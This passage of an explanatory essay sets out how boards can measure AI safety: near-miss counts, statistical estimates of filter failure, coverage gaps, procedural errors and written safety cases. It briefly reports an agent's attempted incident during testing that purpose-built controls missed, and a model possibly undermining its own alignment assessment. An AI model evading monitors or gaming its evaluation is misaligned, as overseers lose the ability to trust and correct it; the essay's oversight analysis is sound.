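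A near-miss count is more useful when it comes with the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, how long each incident took to discover, and what stopped it. At the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped the worst attempt, and general network monitoring raised the alarm. Those details show an evaluator that its purpose-built controls neither stopped the attempt nor raised the alarm. The institute has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

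Safeguard failure rates are easier to estimate statistically than the chance of a catastrophe, because testers can run thousands of trials instead of waiting years for data. If a filter blocks every one of 30,000 automated attempts to get past it, then by the 3 ÷ n rule its failure rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 in 10,000. An attacker may try something of a different kind, so testers have to keep inventing new attempts.

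They also have to measure whether the safeguard was running. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests but covers only 90% of traffic. The share that gets through is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9%

Raising the filter's accuracy to 99.9% would reduce the share only to 10.1%, while switching it on everywhere would cut it to 1%. Anthropic's contractor conversations went unfiltered because the filter did not cover them, a gap that no test of the filter itself would have found.

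Mistakes in the company's own procedures are worth counting for similar reasons. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors were dangerous with that model, but said the same rigour would not be enough for much more capable ones. A board could ask how many such errors staff found each quarter and how many they had fixed.

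None of these counts shows whether the whole system is safe enough. A safety case tries to show this through a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 resembles one. It lists as a separate claim that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, which made the problem of evaluation awareness explicit and let METR challenge the claim.

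A detailed safety case can also just confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that its writers had relied on the Nimrod's record, assuming it was safe because it had flown for decades.

A board can guard against this by asking the writers to state, before testing begins, which results would make them withdraw their conclusion. Approval should also expire, because the argument for one version of a model may not cover the next. An oil platform stays much the same for years, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or connect it to the internet within weeks.
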